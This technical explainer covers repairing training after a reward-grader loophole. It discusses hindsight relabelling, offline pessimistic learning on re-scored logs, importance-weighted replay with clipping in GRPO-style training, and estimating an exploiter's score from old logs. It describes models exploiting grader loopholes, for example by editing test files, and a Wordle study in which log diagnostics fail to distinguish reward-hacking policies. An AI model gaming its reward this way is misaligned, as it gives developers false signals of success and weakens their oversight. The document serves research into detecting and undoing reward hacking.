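The researchers fixed a bug in the usual procedure before producing those figures. The bug set negative values to zero, so the relabelled weights could never favour a cost objective such as saving energy. On one task, the fix removed the harm entirely. Noisy labels don't explain the remaining harm, since the value function's errors were smaller on relabelled transitions in 34 of the 36 combinations. The value function learned a narrow range of trade-offs well and lost the others. In the harmed cases, the policy delivered less than 90% of the baseline's value on an average of 69% of the possible weightings.

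On a hopping-robot task, relabelling a quarter or half of the transitions did no harm, relabelling three quarters did some, and relabelling all of them did severe harm. Bonin and colleagues then tried a blend of 75% requested weights and 25% achieved weights. This repaired 16 of the 19 harmed combinations and kept the gain in the one that had improved, but it made one previously unaffected combination worse. They tested only simulated robots with two or three objectives, and the best blend may differ in other settings.

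## Relabelling a fixed dataset: offline learning from wrong rewards

PEBBLE corrects the rewards but keeps training networks that have already learned from the old ones. The cleaner option is to discard the policy and train a new one on the re-scored log. The new policy can start from random weights for a robot, or from the checkpoint saved before reinforcement learning for a language model. Its weights then contain no updates from wrong rewards, but the result depends on what the exploiting policy did in the logged episodes.

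### Three logs

Suppose three logs each hold 1,000 attempts at similar coding tasks, and in each attempt the model either works honestly or exploits a loophole. The old grader gave a reward of 1 to every exploit and every honest success. The repaired grader gives every exploit 0.

It is easy to mislead a learner that picks whatever has the highest average reward, because something that worked on both of its only two tries has a perfect average. An offline learner can't try it again to check, so most offline algorithms use pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of an action when the data contain little evidence about it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of theory, explains that online algorithms usually do the opposite: they raise uncertain estimates so that the agent goes to those states and collects data. One pessimistic method in the survey estimates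 the value of action a in state s as

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + expected value of the next state − Γ(s, a)

where the penalty Γ grows with the uncertainty. For the three logs a simple version will do: the average reward minus 1/√n, where n is how often the log shows the behaviour.

| Log | Honest attempts (successes) | Exploits | Old rewards: honest | Old rewards: exploit | Corrected: honest | Corrected: exploit |
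|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly honest | 950 (700) | 50 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.70 | −0.14 |
| Mixed | 500 (250) | 500 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.46 | −0.04 |
| Almost only exploits | 50 (0) | 950 | −0.14 | 0.97 | −0.14 | −0.03 |

Exploits make up only 5% of the episodes in the mostly honest log, but the learner still prefers them under the old rewards because they always passed, while honest work failed about a quarter of the time. With the corrected rewards, the learner prefers honest work. If the log had held 11 exploits or fewer, the penalty alone would have led the learner to prefer honest work, even with the old rewards.

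The corrected rewards also work on the mixed log, because it contains 250 honest successes for the learner to favour. Those successes may cluster on easy tasks. If the model cheated mainly where honest work was hard, the log has no honest solutions to the hard tasks, and relabelling can't add them.

When the log consists almost entirely of exploits, the learner still picks the exploit after the correction. Both behaviours now have an average reward of 0, and the exploit has the smaller penalty because it appears 950 times in the log. If the grader scored exploits below failures, the learner would choose honest attempts instead, but every honest attempt in the log failed.

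Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this requirement coverage. Roughly, data cover a policy if the situations and actions that the policy would produce appear often enough in the data. Choosing by average reward requires coverage of every candidate policy, since any rarely tried one might look good by luck. With pessimism, the data need to cover only the policy that the developer hopes to match. In a single choice between options, the pessimistic learner picks the option with the highest lower bound on its reward. The chosen option's true reward is at least its own lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of the best option. So the loss is at most the gap between the best option's true reward and its lower bound, which is small if the data contain many examples of that option. For the log of almost only exploits, this guarantees a policy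 about as good as the best one that the log covers, which earns 0.

### Good scores from wrong rewards

Pessimism also has a side effect, which Li, Misra and colleagues found by training on rewards they knew to be wrong (*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). They took stored episodes of simulated robots from D4RL, a standard benchmark, and replaced every reward in one of three ways: with zero, with a random number between 0 and 1, or with the negative of the true reward. They then trained about 16,000 policies with five offline algorithms, including the policies trained to choose settings.

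The table gives average scores for ATAC, one of the more pessimistic algorithms. A score of 0 matches a policy that acts at random, and 100 matches an expert.

| Robot and dataset | Average in the data | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
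| Walker, medium-replay | 14.8 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

The hopper is a one-legged robot that should move forward quickly without falling. On its medium dataset, which comes from a single half-trained policy, training with any of the three sets of wrong rewards gave better results than training with the true ones.

The explanation is that an episode stops when the hopper falls, so the data contain nothing about what happens afterwards. A pessimistic algorithm gives unrecorded states a very low value, which makes falling look like the worst outcome whatever the rewards are. Suppose an episode can last 1,000 steps, and the algorithm subtracts 1 point for each step outside the data. With zero rewards, a policy that stays upright gets 0, and one that falls after 200 steps gets −800. If the negated rewards subtract 0.3 points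 for each step of good hopping, the totals are −300 and −860. Staying upright scores higher in both cases, and in this dataset the hoppers that lasted longest also had the highest true scores.

Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. Imitating the data one action at a time doesn't have the same effect, because an action that is common in the data can still lead to a fall later. In their small grid world, an agent had to reach a key and avoid lava. The episode ended early if the agent touched lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. An imitator failed, while a pessimistic learner reached the key with any of the three wrong rewards.

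The medium-replay datasets are closer to a developer's log, because each contains everything a policy did during training until it reached the medium level. Wrong rewards lowered ATAC's scores on them by 18 to 53 points, although the scores stayed well above the average in the data. Varied data contain many ways to avoid unrecorded states, some much better than others, so the learner needs the reward to choose between them. The half-cheetah's episodes are all the same length, so survival doesn't indicate quality. On the half-cheetah dataset that mixes medium and expert episodes, ATAC with wrong rewards scored below the average in the data.

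The effect also depends on the algorithm. CQL, a popular offline method, scored 81.4 on the walker's medium dataset with true rewards, but 2.0 with zero rewards and 1.2 with random rewards.

Two choices in the experiments made the task easier than it would be for a developer with a bad grader. Li and colleagues tuned up to four settings of each algorithm separately for every dataset and kind of reward, and picked the best by true score. They also deleted the transitions in which a hopper or walker fell before training on wrong rewards. If they had kept those transitions, a policy could have fallen and still stayed within the data. The deletion made little difference to ATAC's scores with true rewards, but it gave the algorithms information about the task that the wrong rewards lack.

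### The conditions of the theorem

Li and colleagues also proved that a pessimistic learner can do well on wrong rewards, under these conditions:

- Every reward in the data lies between −1 and 1.
- At least one policy can stay entirely within the data.
- Letting a policy leave the data very slightly gains it very little extra reward, and the data cover the best policy that never leaves.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough that no reward in the data makes up for leaving them.
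- The data have a positive bias. This means that any policy that nearly maximises the wrong rewards, while staying almost entirely within the data, has a true score within ε of the best possible.

With high probability, the learned policy then satisfies

best true score − learned policy's true score ≤ ε + O(ι)

where ι shrinks as the dataset grows and the algorithm becomes more pessimistic. The discounted chance that the policy leaves the data is also at most ι.

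Offline learning can succeed with wrong rewards mostly because of the positive bias in the data, and Li and colleagues give three ways data can have it. The wrong rewards may rank the policies within the data in the same order as the true rewards do. The data may come from an optimal policy, so a learner that stays within the data copies that policy. Or bad episodes may end early, as the hopper's did.

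A log with a loophole usually fails all three conditions. The grader ranks cheating at or above honest work, the logging policy was not optimal, and exploited episodes don't stop early, since the grader counts them as successes. Even a few exploits can remove the bias. Li and colleagues note that data from an expert who occasionally takes a terrible action may not have it, because the data then includes that action. The 50 exploits in the mostly honest log have the same effect.

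### What this means for a loophole

A loophole in the grader may do little harm in offline training if none of the stored episodes used it. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026), for example, trains code models on CodeNet, a fixed collection of program submissions, with rewards from their recorded test results. If the tests had a loophole that no submitter had used, the dataset would contain no example of it to reinforce. Online training against the same tests would give the model thousands of chances to find the loophole.

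When exploits dominate the log, the same mechanism works against the developer, because an agent that stays within the data keeps exploiting. Li and colleagues warn of this for social biases, which they say developers can't easily remove by relabelling the data with a different reward. They did not test it on a dataset full of exploits. The nearest evidence is their set of episodes from robots that acted at random, which showed almost no good behaviour even with the right rewards. On the half-cheetah, ATAC scored 2.2 whether the rewards were true, zero, random or negated. The less cautious CQL reached 30.7 with true rewards, which is far from expert level but suggests that some algorithms can learn a little skill from poor data.

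Developers who have relabelled a log can test whether the corrected rewards affect what a policy learns. They can train one policy on the corrected rewards and another with every reward set to zero, then compare the two on new tasks with the repaired grader. If the scores are close, the first policy's behaviour comes from the mix of episodes in the log, and further work on the rewards won't change much. Li and colleagues recommend the same comparison for judging offline benchmarks.

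Removing bad episodes may work better than relabelling them for a pessimistic learner, because it avoids behaviour that is missing from the data. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe transition from the data for 16 simulated safety tasks and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. ATAC, one of these algorithms, met the safety limit on about half of the tasks, as did the best specialised safety method for each task. Deletion failed on tasks in which a robot has to circle within boundaries, where the policies exceeded the limit several times over.

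Errors in other parts of a log can do more damage than wrong rewards. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, report that even algorithms designed for corrupted data fail when the recorded observations are wrong or when several kinds of corruption occur together. They changed the optimiser to favour solutions that are stable under small changes to the weights, which improved two strong algorithms on D4RL. A sandbox log with missing or altered tool results may therefore be a bigger problem than one with wrong grades.

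### Relabelling data collected for no task

A log from an agent that was trying many different things is the opposite of an exploit-heavy log. In *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2022) gave simulated robots a "curiosity" reward, which was high in states that the agent's own models predicted poorly. They then replaced the curiosity rewards with those of 14 tasks and trained a new policy for each task offline. For comparison, they did the same with data from an agent that had been learning the task itself.

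With 5 million transitions, the exploration data were enough for every task except the four involving a two-legged walker. In a harder, sparse-reward version of a task about catching a ball in a cup, a policy trained on an agent's random movements scored 0, one trained on the best exploration data scored 965, and one trained on the task-specific data scored 975. In the basic walking task, the best exploration data gave a score of 456, against 980 for the task-specific data. These comparisons somewhat overstate how well exploration did, because the 965 and 456 come from whichever exploring agent turned out best on that task, and each figure is the median of only three training runs.

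Across the exploration datasets, the number of transitions predicted the final score better than the average, total or 80th-percentile reward in the data. Lambert and colleagues also found that data from an agent trained on one goal could be worse than exploration data when the goal changed slightly. A run that exploits a loophole is an extreme case, because the policy was in effect learning a different task. The early part of its log may be the most useful, since the model was still trying different approaches then. A developer who keeps only the latest episodes to save storage may be left with only exploits.

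### Logs from language-model agents

Work on language-model agents has so far mostly tried to learn more from failed episodes. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies hindsight relabelling to them. An agent that compares seven suppliers and picks one just above the price cap has failed the request, but the same steps would correctly answer a request for a comparison without that cap. One language model writes a new request that the recorded steps satisfy, and a second model from a different developer checks it.

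Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful episodes from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, relabelled the failures with new requests, and used supervised training on the results. On 200 separate tasks, the models' success rates were 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points higher than those of models trained on the successes alone. A control group trained on the same failures with their original requests did 12 to 13 points worse than the relabelled group, and marking those failures as failed recovered less than one point of that gap. Since both groups used the same episodes, nearly all of the gain came from the new labels. The relabelling cost $2.98, and human raters judged 97.1% of the new requests correct.

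AgentHER leaves successful episodes unchanged, so after a loophole is found the developer would first have to run the repaired grader to reclassify the exploited episodes as failures.

Other methods look for good steps inside bad episodes. *AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains agents from one batch of unfiltered episodes in an application that has no grader. It assigns credit to individual actions afterwards, so that informative actions count more in training and ineffective ones count less. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), describes BCPG-NSA, which cuts long wrong answers into segments, uses two judges to find the correct segments, and trains on those while keeping the model close to the logged behaviour. Such methods could help when almost every logged episode is an exploit, because an agent that ends by editing the test file may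 first have read the code and found the bug, and those steps are worth keeping. But the credit comes from another judge, which can have loopholes of its own.

Pessimism suits some production logs better than others. *SeqRoute* (2026) takes records of which language model handled each user request when no budget applied, adds budget limits in hindsight, and trains a conservative routing policy on the result. Where the data give no evidence that the budget would last after an expensive call, the policy falls back on a cheap one. That default is sensible for controlling spending, but a pessimistic policy trained on an exploit-heavy log would fall back on the exploit.

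A corrected log with mostly negative rewards creates another problem for language models. Offline training can give correct answers a reward of +1 and incorrect ones −1, which pushes the model away from the incorrect answers. The gradient of an answer's log-probability grows in proportion to 1/probability as the answer becomes less likely. If training cuts an answer's probability from 1% to 0.1%, the next push against it can be ten times as strong. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns that this cycle can end in model collapse. It describes a weighting that weakens the push against wrong answers the model already finds unlikely and strengthens updates for correct answers it finds likely. The second effect has little to act on when the log contains almost only exploits, because few of its answers are correct.

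## Replaying old language-model answers with importance weights

Training a new policy on the corrected log discards the current model, including its mistakes. A developer who wants to keep that model can continue training it with re-scored old answers mixed into its batches. PEBBLE does this with robots and needs no importance weights because it learns a value function. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists such methods as unexplored for language models. The usual policy-gradient training needs the weights, which often make learning unstable or inefficient, according to the survey.

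### The weighted update

Call the logging policy μ and the current policy π. The developer wants to raise the average corrected reward of answers from π. If π had just written the answers, the update would be the average of

A′(y) · ∇ log π(y)

over those answers, where A′(y) is the advantage of answer y under the corrected rewards. But the logged answers come from μ. An average is a sum over all possible answers, each multiplied by its probability, so multiplying and dividing each term by μ(y) turns it into an average over answers from μ:

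Σ π(y) · A′(y) · ∇ log π(y) = Σ μ(y) · [π(y) / μ(y)] · A′(y) · ∇ log π(y)

The fraction in brackets is the importance weight, w(y). With n logged answers, the update becomes

(1/n) · Σ w(y) · A′(y) · ∇ log π(y)

This works only if μ could have written every answer that π might write.

Re-scoring changes A′ but not w, so log-probabilities recorded under the faulty grader are still valid. The formula also applies to agents that use tools. The probability of an agent's episode includes the probability of each tool result, but those factors are the same for both policies and cancel in w, as Li shows in the documentation of verl, an open-source training library.

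One detail of the implementation can ruin the update. Training software finds the gradient automatically from a loss formula, and w depends on the current weights too. Li warns that the software must treat w as a constant. Otherwise it computes

w · (1 + log π(y)) · ∇ log π(y)

For an answer with a log-probability of −200, the extra factor is −199, so the update would be 199 times too large and point the wrong way.

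### An exploit that grew from 10% to 80%

Suppose the logging policy exploited a loophole on 10% of attempts, solved the task honestly on 30% and failed on 60%. The current policy's rates for these outcomes are 80%, 10% and 10%. The log holds 1,000 episodes, and the repaired grader gives a reward of 1 only to honest solutions.

| Behaviour | Logged episodes | Weight | Total weight | Corrected advantage | Total push |
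|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 100 | 8 | 800 | −0.1 | −80 |
| Honest solution | 300 | 1/3 | 100 | +0.9 | +90 |
| Failure | 600 | 1/6 | 100 | −0.1 | −10 |

The total weights match the mix that the current policy would produce in 1,000 new episodes. The average corrected reward of that mix is 0.1, which is the baseline for the advantages. Total weight times advantage gives the total push, which equals the average push from 1,000 new episodes.

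Without weights, the average reward in the log is 0.3, and the pushes are −30 for exploits, +210 for honest solutions and −180 for failures. This update still favours honest work, so leaving out the weights doesn't necessarily ruin it. But most of its downward push goes to failures, which the current policy now rarely produces, so the update suits the logging policy better than the current one.

The price of the weights is noise, because 100 exploited episodes carry 80% of the total weight. The effective sample size measures this:

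(sum of weights)² / (n × sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (1,000 × 6,450) ≈ 0.155

After weighting, the 1,000 old episodes are about as useful as 155 new answers from the current model, which would all have equal weight. That is a ratio of about 15%, and the sample code in *Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025), the usage guide for verl, gives a warning when the ratio is below 0.3.

An effective sample size of 15% is a best case, because each weight belongs to one exact answer rather than to a type of behaviour. The exploits in the log have an average weight of 8, but the current model may have settled on one wording of the trick. Old exploits in that wording would then have much larger weights and the rest would have weights near zero, which would lower the effective sample size below 15%.

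Importance weights work less well if the exploit was rare when the log was made. Suppose the logging policy exploited on 0.1% of attempts and still solved 30% honestly. Each exploit would have a weight of 800, and the 1,000 episodes would have an effective sample size below two. There is also a 37% chance that the log contains no exploits, in which case the weights are similar to one another and the effective sample size looks healthy at 84%. The problem is visible in the average weight, which is about 0.2 when it should be close to 1. Li's sample code warns about averages below 0.5 or above 2.

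A developer could also restore the checkpoint from before the exploit spread and train it on the later episodes. If the two policies in the example swap roles, the weights are 1/8, 3 and 6, and the effective sample size is 22%, which is somewhat better. However, only 100 of the 1,000 episodes are honest solutions.

### Whole answers and single tokens

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its weight is the product of the token ratios π/μ. This weight can grow quickly with the answer's length. In Li's example, the current policy π makes each token 1.1 times as likely as the logging policy μ did, so the weight is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, over 10 tokens and about 13,780 over 100 tokens. A trainer that rejects answers with large weights would keep the short answer and drop the long one, although the two policies differ by the same amount per token. The model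 would then learn mostly from short answers.

Most old answers get weights below 1. Averaged over answers generated by the old policy μ, the logarithm of a token ratio is negative whenever the policies differ. If that average is −0.01, a typical answer of 1,000 tokens has a weight of about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.00005. The weights must still average 1, so a few answers have very large ones. Weighting whole answers therefore gives estimates that are unbiased (right on average) but very noisy.

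Small recording errors multiply in the same way. Li notes that identical weights can give different probabilities if generation and training use different software or numerical precision. An error of 0.001 in each token's log-probability, always in the same direction, would change the weight of a 5,000-token answer by a factor of about 148. This is a reason to save the original log-probabilities even if the old checkpoint is available.

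PPO-family methods, including GRPO, instead weight each token's update by that token's ratio alone, so the largest ratio in an answer affects only one token. But a token's ratio ignores how likely the current policy is to reach that point in the answer. Suppose an exploit starts with a command that opens the test file. The current policy is 8 times as likely as the old one to write that command, and just as likely to write the rest of the exploit once it has written the command. Whole-answer weighting gives every token a weight of 8, while per-token weighting gives 8 to the command and 1 to everything after it, so most of the exploit gets an eighth of the weight it should.

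Li puts the bias of token weights on the order of T² · Δ, where T is the length of the answer and Δ is the largest divergence between the two policies at any token. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which Li co-wrote, shows that the classical error bounds of this form are useless for long answers. With 1,000 tokens and a divergence of 0.001, T² · Δ is 1,000, while the reward is 0 or 1. The paper derives tighter bounds, but they still depend on the largest divergence. Adjusting individual tokens can't control that divergence, so the paper excludes whole answers instead.

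### Capping and rejecting weights

Trainers reduce the noise by truncation, which lowers any weight above a cap to the cap, or by rejection, which drops answers whose weights fall outside a range. verl's default cap is 2, and one of its ready-made settings also rejects answers with weights outside 0.5 to 2. Applied to the 10%-to-80% example, they have these effects:

| Treatment | Exploit weight | Honest weight | Failure weight | Exploits' share of total weight | Effective sample size |
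|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 80% | 15.5% |
| Cap at 2 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 50% | 35.6% |
| Reject above 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0% | 80% |
| Reject outside 0.5 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

As the effective sample size improves, the correction gets weaker. Capping the weights cuts the push against each exploit to a quarter and raises the effective sample size above the warning level of 0.3. Rejecting every answer with a weight above 2 gives the highest effective sample size, but leaves no exploits in the batch to push against. The last treatment rejects the whole batch. A developer who calculates the effective sample size only after capping could easily conclude that the old log is in good shape.

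Li recommends rejecting the answers with the largest weights if they are probably garbage. In a re-scored log, those answers are exploits whose rewards are now correct. Rejecting them as garbage would discard the logged answers that are most informative about the current model's habit of exploiting the loophole.

verl can also rescale the weights so that they average 1. After capping, the average in the example is 0.4, so rescaling multiplies every weight by 2.5. This restores the overall size of the update, but exploits still have only half of the total weight where they should have 80%.

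Li suggests testing the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is the whole-answer weight raised to the power 1/T, so that long answers don't fail merely because they are long. This mean is 1.1 for both the 10-token and the 100-token answer, so they pass or fail together. Both would fail under the usual limits of 0.999 to 1.001. The test removes the length bias, but with limits this tight it accepts only answers from a policy very close to the current one.

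Li recommends token weights for slightly stale data, whole-answer weights for replay buffers, and the geometric mean for long reasoning or agent episodes. The log of a long coding run is both old and long, so whole-answer weights would be extremely noisy and the geometric-mean test would reject nearly everything.

### What clipping does to a corrected reward

GRPO also limits each token's update by clipping. With ρ for the token's ratio and A for its advantage, the trainer maximises the smaller of

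ρ · A and clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A

where clip moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest end of it. If A is positive, the trainer stops raising the token's probability once it is 20% above the logged one. If A is negative, it stops lowering the probability once it is 20% below.

The clipping rule suits a re-scored exploit fairly well. The exploit now has a negative advantage, and the current policy has made its tokens more likely, so their ratios are above 1. Clipping doesn't stop the downward push on a token until its probability falls below 80% of the logged value. Honest answers that the model has drifted away from get an upward push under the same rule. Replay can therefore undo much of the drift since the episodes were logged, but clipping limits how far it can push an exploit's probability below its logged level.

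The verl documentation also describes a variant that uses separate ratios for clipping and for correcting for the logging policy. The clipping ratio compares the current policy with a copy of it made at the start of each training round, so each round can change the model only a little, however old the data. A capped weight accounts for the difference between that copy and the logging policy.

Recent experiments suggest that in ordinary training the clipping matters more than the weighting. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) finds that the correction is unnecessary in common settings, and that the ratio helps because clipping keeps each step small. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested this on a 1-billion-parameter model learning grade-school mathematics. Each batch of 256 answers supplied 32 updates in a row, so the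 last update used data 32 updates old. Training on fresh answers gave an accuracy of 52.6%, and two methods with clipped ratios matched it, at 52.1% to 53.8%. Ignoring the staleness gave 48.1% and 49.1% on two random seeds, and multiplying by unclipped ratios gave 48.0% and 46.3%. Both papers studied small drifts under an unchanged reward, so they give little reason to skip the weights when a model's rate of exploiting the loophole has risen from 10% to 80%.

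### How old the answers can be

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, trained on much older answers. Their standard GRPO runs generated new answers every 4 updates. They raised this interval to 1,024 and trained for 4,096 updates, so each run generated new answers only four times. With the usual clipping, accuracy fell on all five models they tested, because more and more tokens left the clipping range and stopped contributing. Widening the range to 0–5 restored the early progress, but the run later collapsed.

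They traced the collapse to answers with negative advantages. After many updates against the same old answers, some tokens fell below one ten-thousandth of their logged probability. Ignoring those tokens didn't prevent the collapse, but ignoring the tokens after them did. The later tokens had ordinary ratios, so the trainer kept sharply lowering their probability, although the current model would almost never write the beginning before them. Token weights introduce this bias because they leave out how unlikely that beginning is, whereas a whole-answer weight would have been close to zero.

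Their method, μ-GRPO, keeps the wider range and drops any negative-advantage answer that contains such a token. On average this removed 0.2% to 4% of the tokens, depending on the model. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, new answers every 4 updates | GRPO, every 1,024 | μ-GRPO, every 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% |
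| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% |

μ-GRPO matched or beat standard GRPO on four of the five models and took about two thirds of the time. All the figures come from each run's best checkpoint on the same benchmarks, which flatters every column. On a coding task it reached 38.6%, against 39.3% for GRPO, in less than half the time. There was a limit, though. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained for all 4,096 updates on answers from the starting model, its accuracy was 45.7%, compared with 48.0% when it wrote new answers four times.

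Re-scored exploits would become negative-advantage answers of this kind. Their ratios would be high at first, because the current model favours them, and would fall if the repair worked. Continued replay of the same exploits could then reach the point where Tian and colleagues' runs collapsed. A developer would need that team's filter or regular batches of new answers, and probably both.

A second group recommends a much shorter limit. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, kept a buffer of old answers and added some of them to each new batch. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they compared limits on the age of a replayed answer:

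| Oldest answer allowed | Average accuracy | Prompts solved at least once in several tries |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 15.75% | 27.64% |
| 1 step | 16.49% | 29.59% |
| 10 steps | 16.58% | 32.35% |
| 60 steps | 15.28% | 26.66% |

These figures come from a single random seed. In the main comparison, with three seeds, the version with a 10-step limit beat GRPO by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points on models of three sizes. At the largest size, 4 billion parameters, the gain was 1.66 points, and the method's standard deviation across seeds was 2.25. Simpler ways of choosing old answers did worse than no replay at that size.

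The limits of 10 and 1,024 aren't directly comparable because Yoo and colleagues trained for only 200 steps and used clipping close to the usual range, while Tian and colleagues widened the range and filtered the dangerous answers. Yoo and colleagues also say that their updates are biased and uncorrected. Their clipped ratio limits how much an old answer can influence an update, but doesn't reweight the answer to match the current policy.

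Other work also supports caution about old data. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell for GRPO and two related algorithms as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), runs on stale answers followed nearly identical curves and collapsed at the same batch, whatever the random seed. This suggests that the training set-up caused the collapse and that rerunning it with a new seed wouldn't help.

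The main experiments by Tian and colleagues and all of those by Yoo and colleagues used mathematics problems, with a program checking the final answer. The graders were sound and did not change. The model drifted away from its old answers because it was getting better at the task, and the rewards on those answers still favoured that drift. A model that has exploited a loophole has instead drifted towards behaviour that the new rewards penalise. Neither group tested this case, so their limits on the age of replayed answers are at best a rough guide.

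If the 1,024-update figure carried over, it would cover only the last eighth of a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. That part of the log is also likely to have the most exploits and the fewest honest solutions. Retroactive Advantage Correction, which carries reward corrections into later updates, is meant for corrections that arrive sooner.

### Replay buffers designed before the loophole was known

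A replay buffer that saves compute during normal training can be a poor log to re-score. Yoo and colleagues more often replay answers with large advantages, positive or negative. In a group of eight with one success, that success has an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible for that group size. This is useful if the success is a rare correct solution to a hard problem. But the first exploit on a hard problem has the same advantage, so the buffer would replay it often and help it spread.

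Their buffer also leaves out groups in which every answer earned the same reward. If one of those answers was an exploit, the corrected rewards would train the model against it, but the buffer doesn't contain the group.

The buffer stores individual answers, each with the advantage computed when it was new. Yoo and colleagues keep those advantages fixed because updating them for the current policy would require generating the whole group of answers again. After correcting a grader, the developer can re-score the old group and recompute its mean without generating new answers. This requires a log of all the group's answers, including those the buffer dropped.

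*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more suitable record. Each entry holds the complete episode with its tool results, the logging policy's log-probabilities, the reward, the step at which the model produced it, and a priority that decays with age. Yoo and colleagues describe a priority that depends on the size of the reward, so after re-scoring, the developer also has to recompute the priorities. Otherwise, the buffer will keep sampling exploits because of their old rewards. When the buffer is full, it deletes the entries with the lowest priority. These are likely to include honest attempts that failed, so the developer still needs a separate archive.

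### Estimating the current model's score from an old log

Importance weights can also estimate how well a policy would do without running it. The estimate is the weighted average of the logged rewards:

estimated score = sum of (weight × reward) / sum of weights

In the 10%-to-80% example, this gives 100 / 1,000, or 10%, the current policy's true rate of honest solutions. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (August 2026) tested how accurate such estimates remain when a policy learns to exploit its reward.

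The game was Wordle, in which a player has six guesses at a hidden word and learns after each guess which letters are right. The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, and it could choose only from a list of 156 words, so the researcher could calculate every probability exactly. An honest policy played 2,000 logged games, choosing at random on 15% of guesses so every word had some chance of appearing in the log. The flawed reward gave more points for right letters in the wrong place than in the right place, so it rewarded delaying the solution.

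Seven attempts to produce an exploiting policy with GRPO failed, even though the researcher changed the flawed reward between attempts to make it easier to exploit. In the sixth, the model began to drag out its games partway through training, then stopped doing so. The seventh removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The researcher then made exploiters by distillation, using supervised training on the moves of a scripted player that tried to maximize the flawed reward. One of them solved more games than the starting model, 64.5% against 53.0%, but took longer over them, so its score for speed was lower, 0.207 against 0.245.

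The table compares each policy's real average on the flawed reward with the estimate from the log. It gives the effective sample size as a share of the 2,000 games, and the researcher decided in advance to distrust any estimate for which that share was below 0.05.

| Policy | Real score | Estimate from the log | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, slightly different training | 0.385 to 0.401 | 0.397 | 0.64 |
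| Trained on the flawed reward, didn't learn the exploit | 0.382 | 0.396 | 0.48 |
| Worse at everything | 0.355 | 0.365 | 0.12 |
| Honest and much better | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.03 |
| Mild exploiter | 0.443 | 0.321 | 0.00 |
| Exploiter that solves more games | 0.524 | 0.507 | 0.00 |
| Strong exploiter | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.00 |

The estimates were accurate for the three policies above the limit. For all three exploiters, the effective sample size rounded to 0.00 of the 2,000 games, which means fewer than 10 games. The estimate for the strong exploiter was still right, but the one for the mild exploiter was off by 0.12, and a developer with only the log couldn't have told which was accurate.

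A low effective sample size doesn't identify an exploiter, however. The much better honest policy also fell below the limit, at 0.03, while the policy that was worse at everything stayed above it. To separate exploitation from distance from the logging policy, the researcher adjusted an honest policy until its weights varied about as much as those of the exploiter that solved more games. The study then compared six diagnostics on the two policies, including effective sample size, the largest weight, and the share of weight held by the top 1% of games. Several separated the policies well, but none met the test for being specific to exploitation, which required a diagnostic to track the gap between flawed reward and true score clearly more closely than it tracked distance. Effective sample size came closest, with a correlation of 0.44 where the test required 0.50, but that result is doubtful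 because the estimate of the gap used the same unreliable weights.

A more promising measure seemed to be the share of a policy's guesses that the logging policy would almost never have made. This share was at most 5% for the honest policies, 12% for the bad one, and 15% or 16% for the exploiters. It could help a developer decide which models to test first. The measure would miss an exploit made of ordinary-looking actions, and the study didn't include one.

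The results come from a single seed, one flawed reward and exploiters that learned from a script. Exploits that develop during reinforcement learning may stay closer to the logging policy, at least early on, which would make the weights more usable. But real answers can be much longer, which would make the weights less usable. The log was already useless for evaluating the exploiters in Wordle, where a game multiplies at most six ratios, and a coding agent's episode can multiply thousands.

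## Adding the reward correction to the next update: Retroactive Advantage Correction

Some accurate graders, such as long test suites, panels of judge models and human reviewers, may return a reward several updates after the model wrote the answer. Training usually continues in the meantime with a quicker, rougher reward, which has already changed the weights by the time the accurate one arrives. A developer who has just re-scored a log is in a similar position. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (Raj, 2026), a workshop paper, proposes a method, RAC, that leaves the old update in place and adds the difference between the two rewards to the next update.

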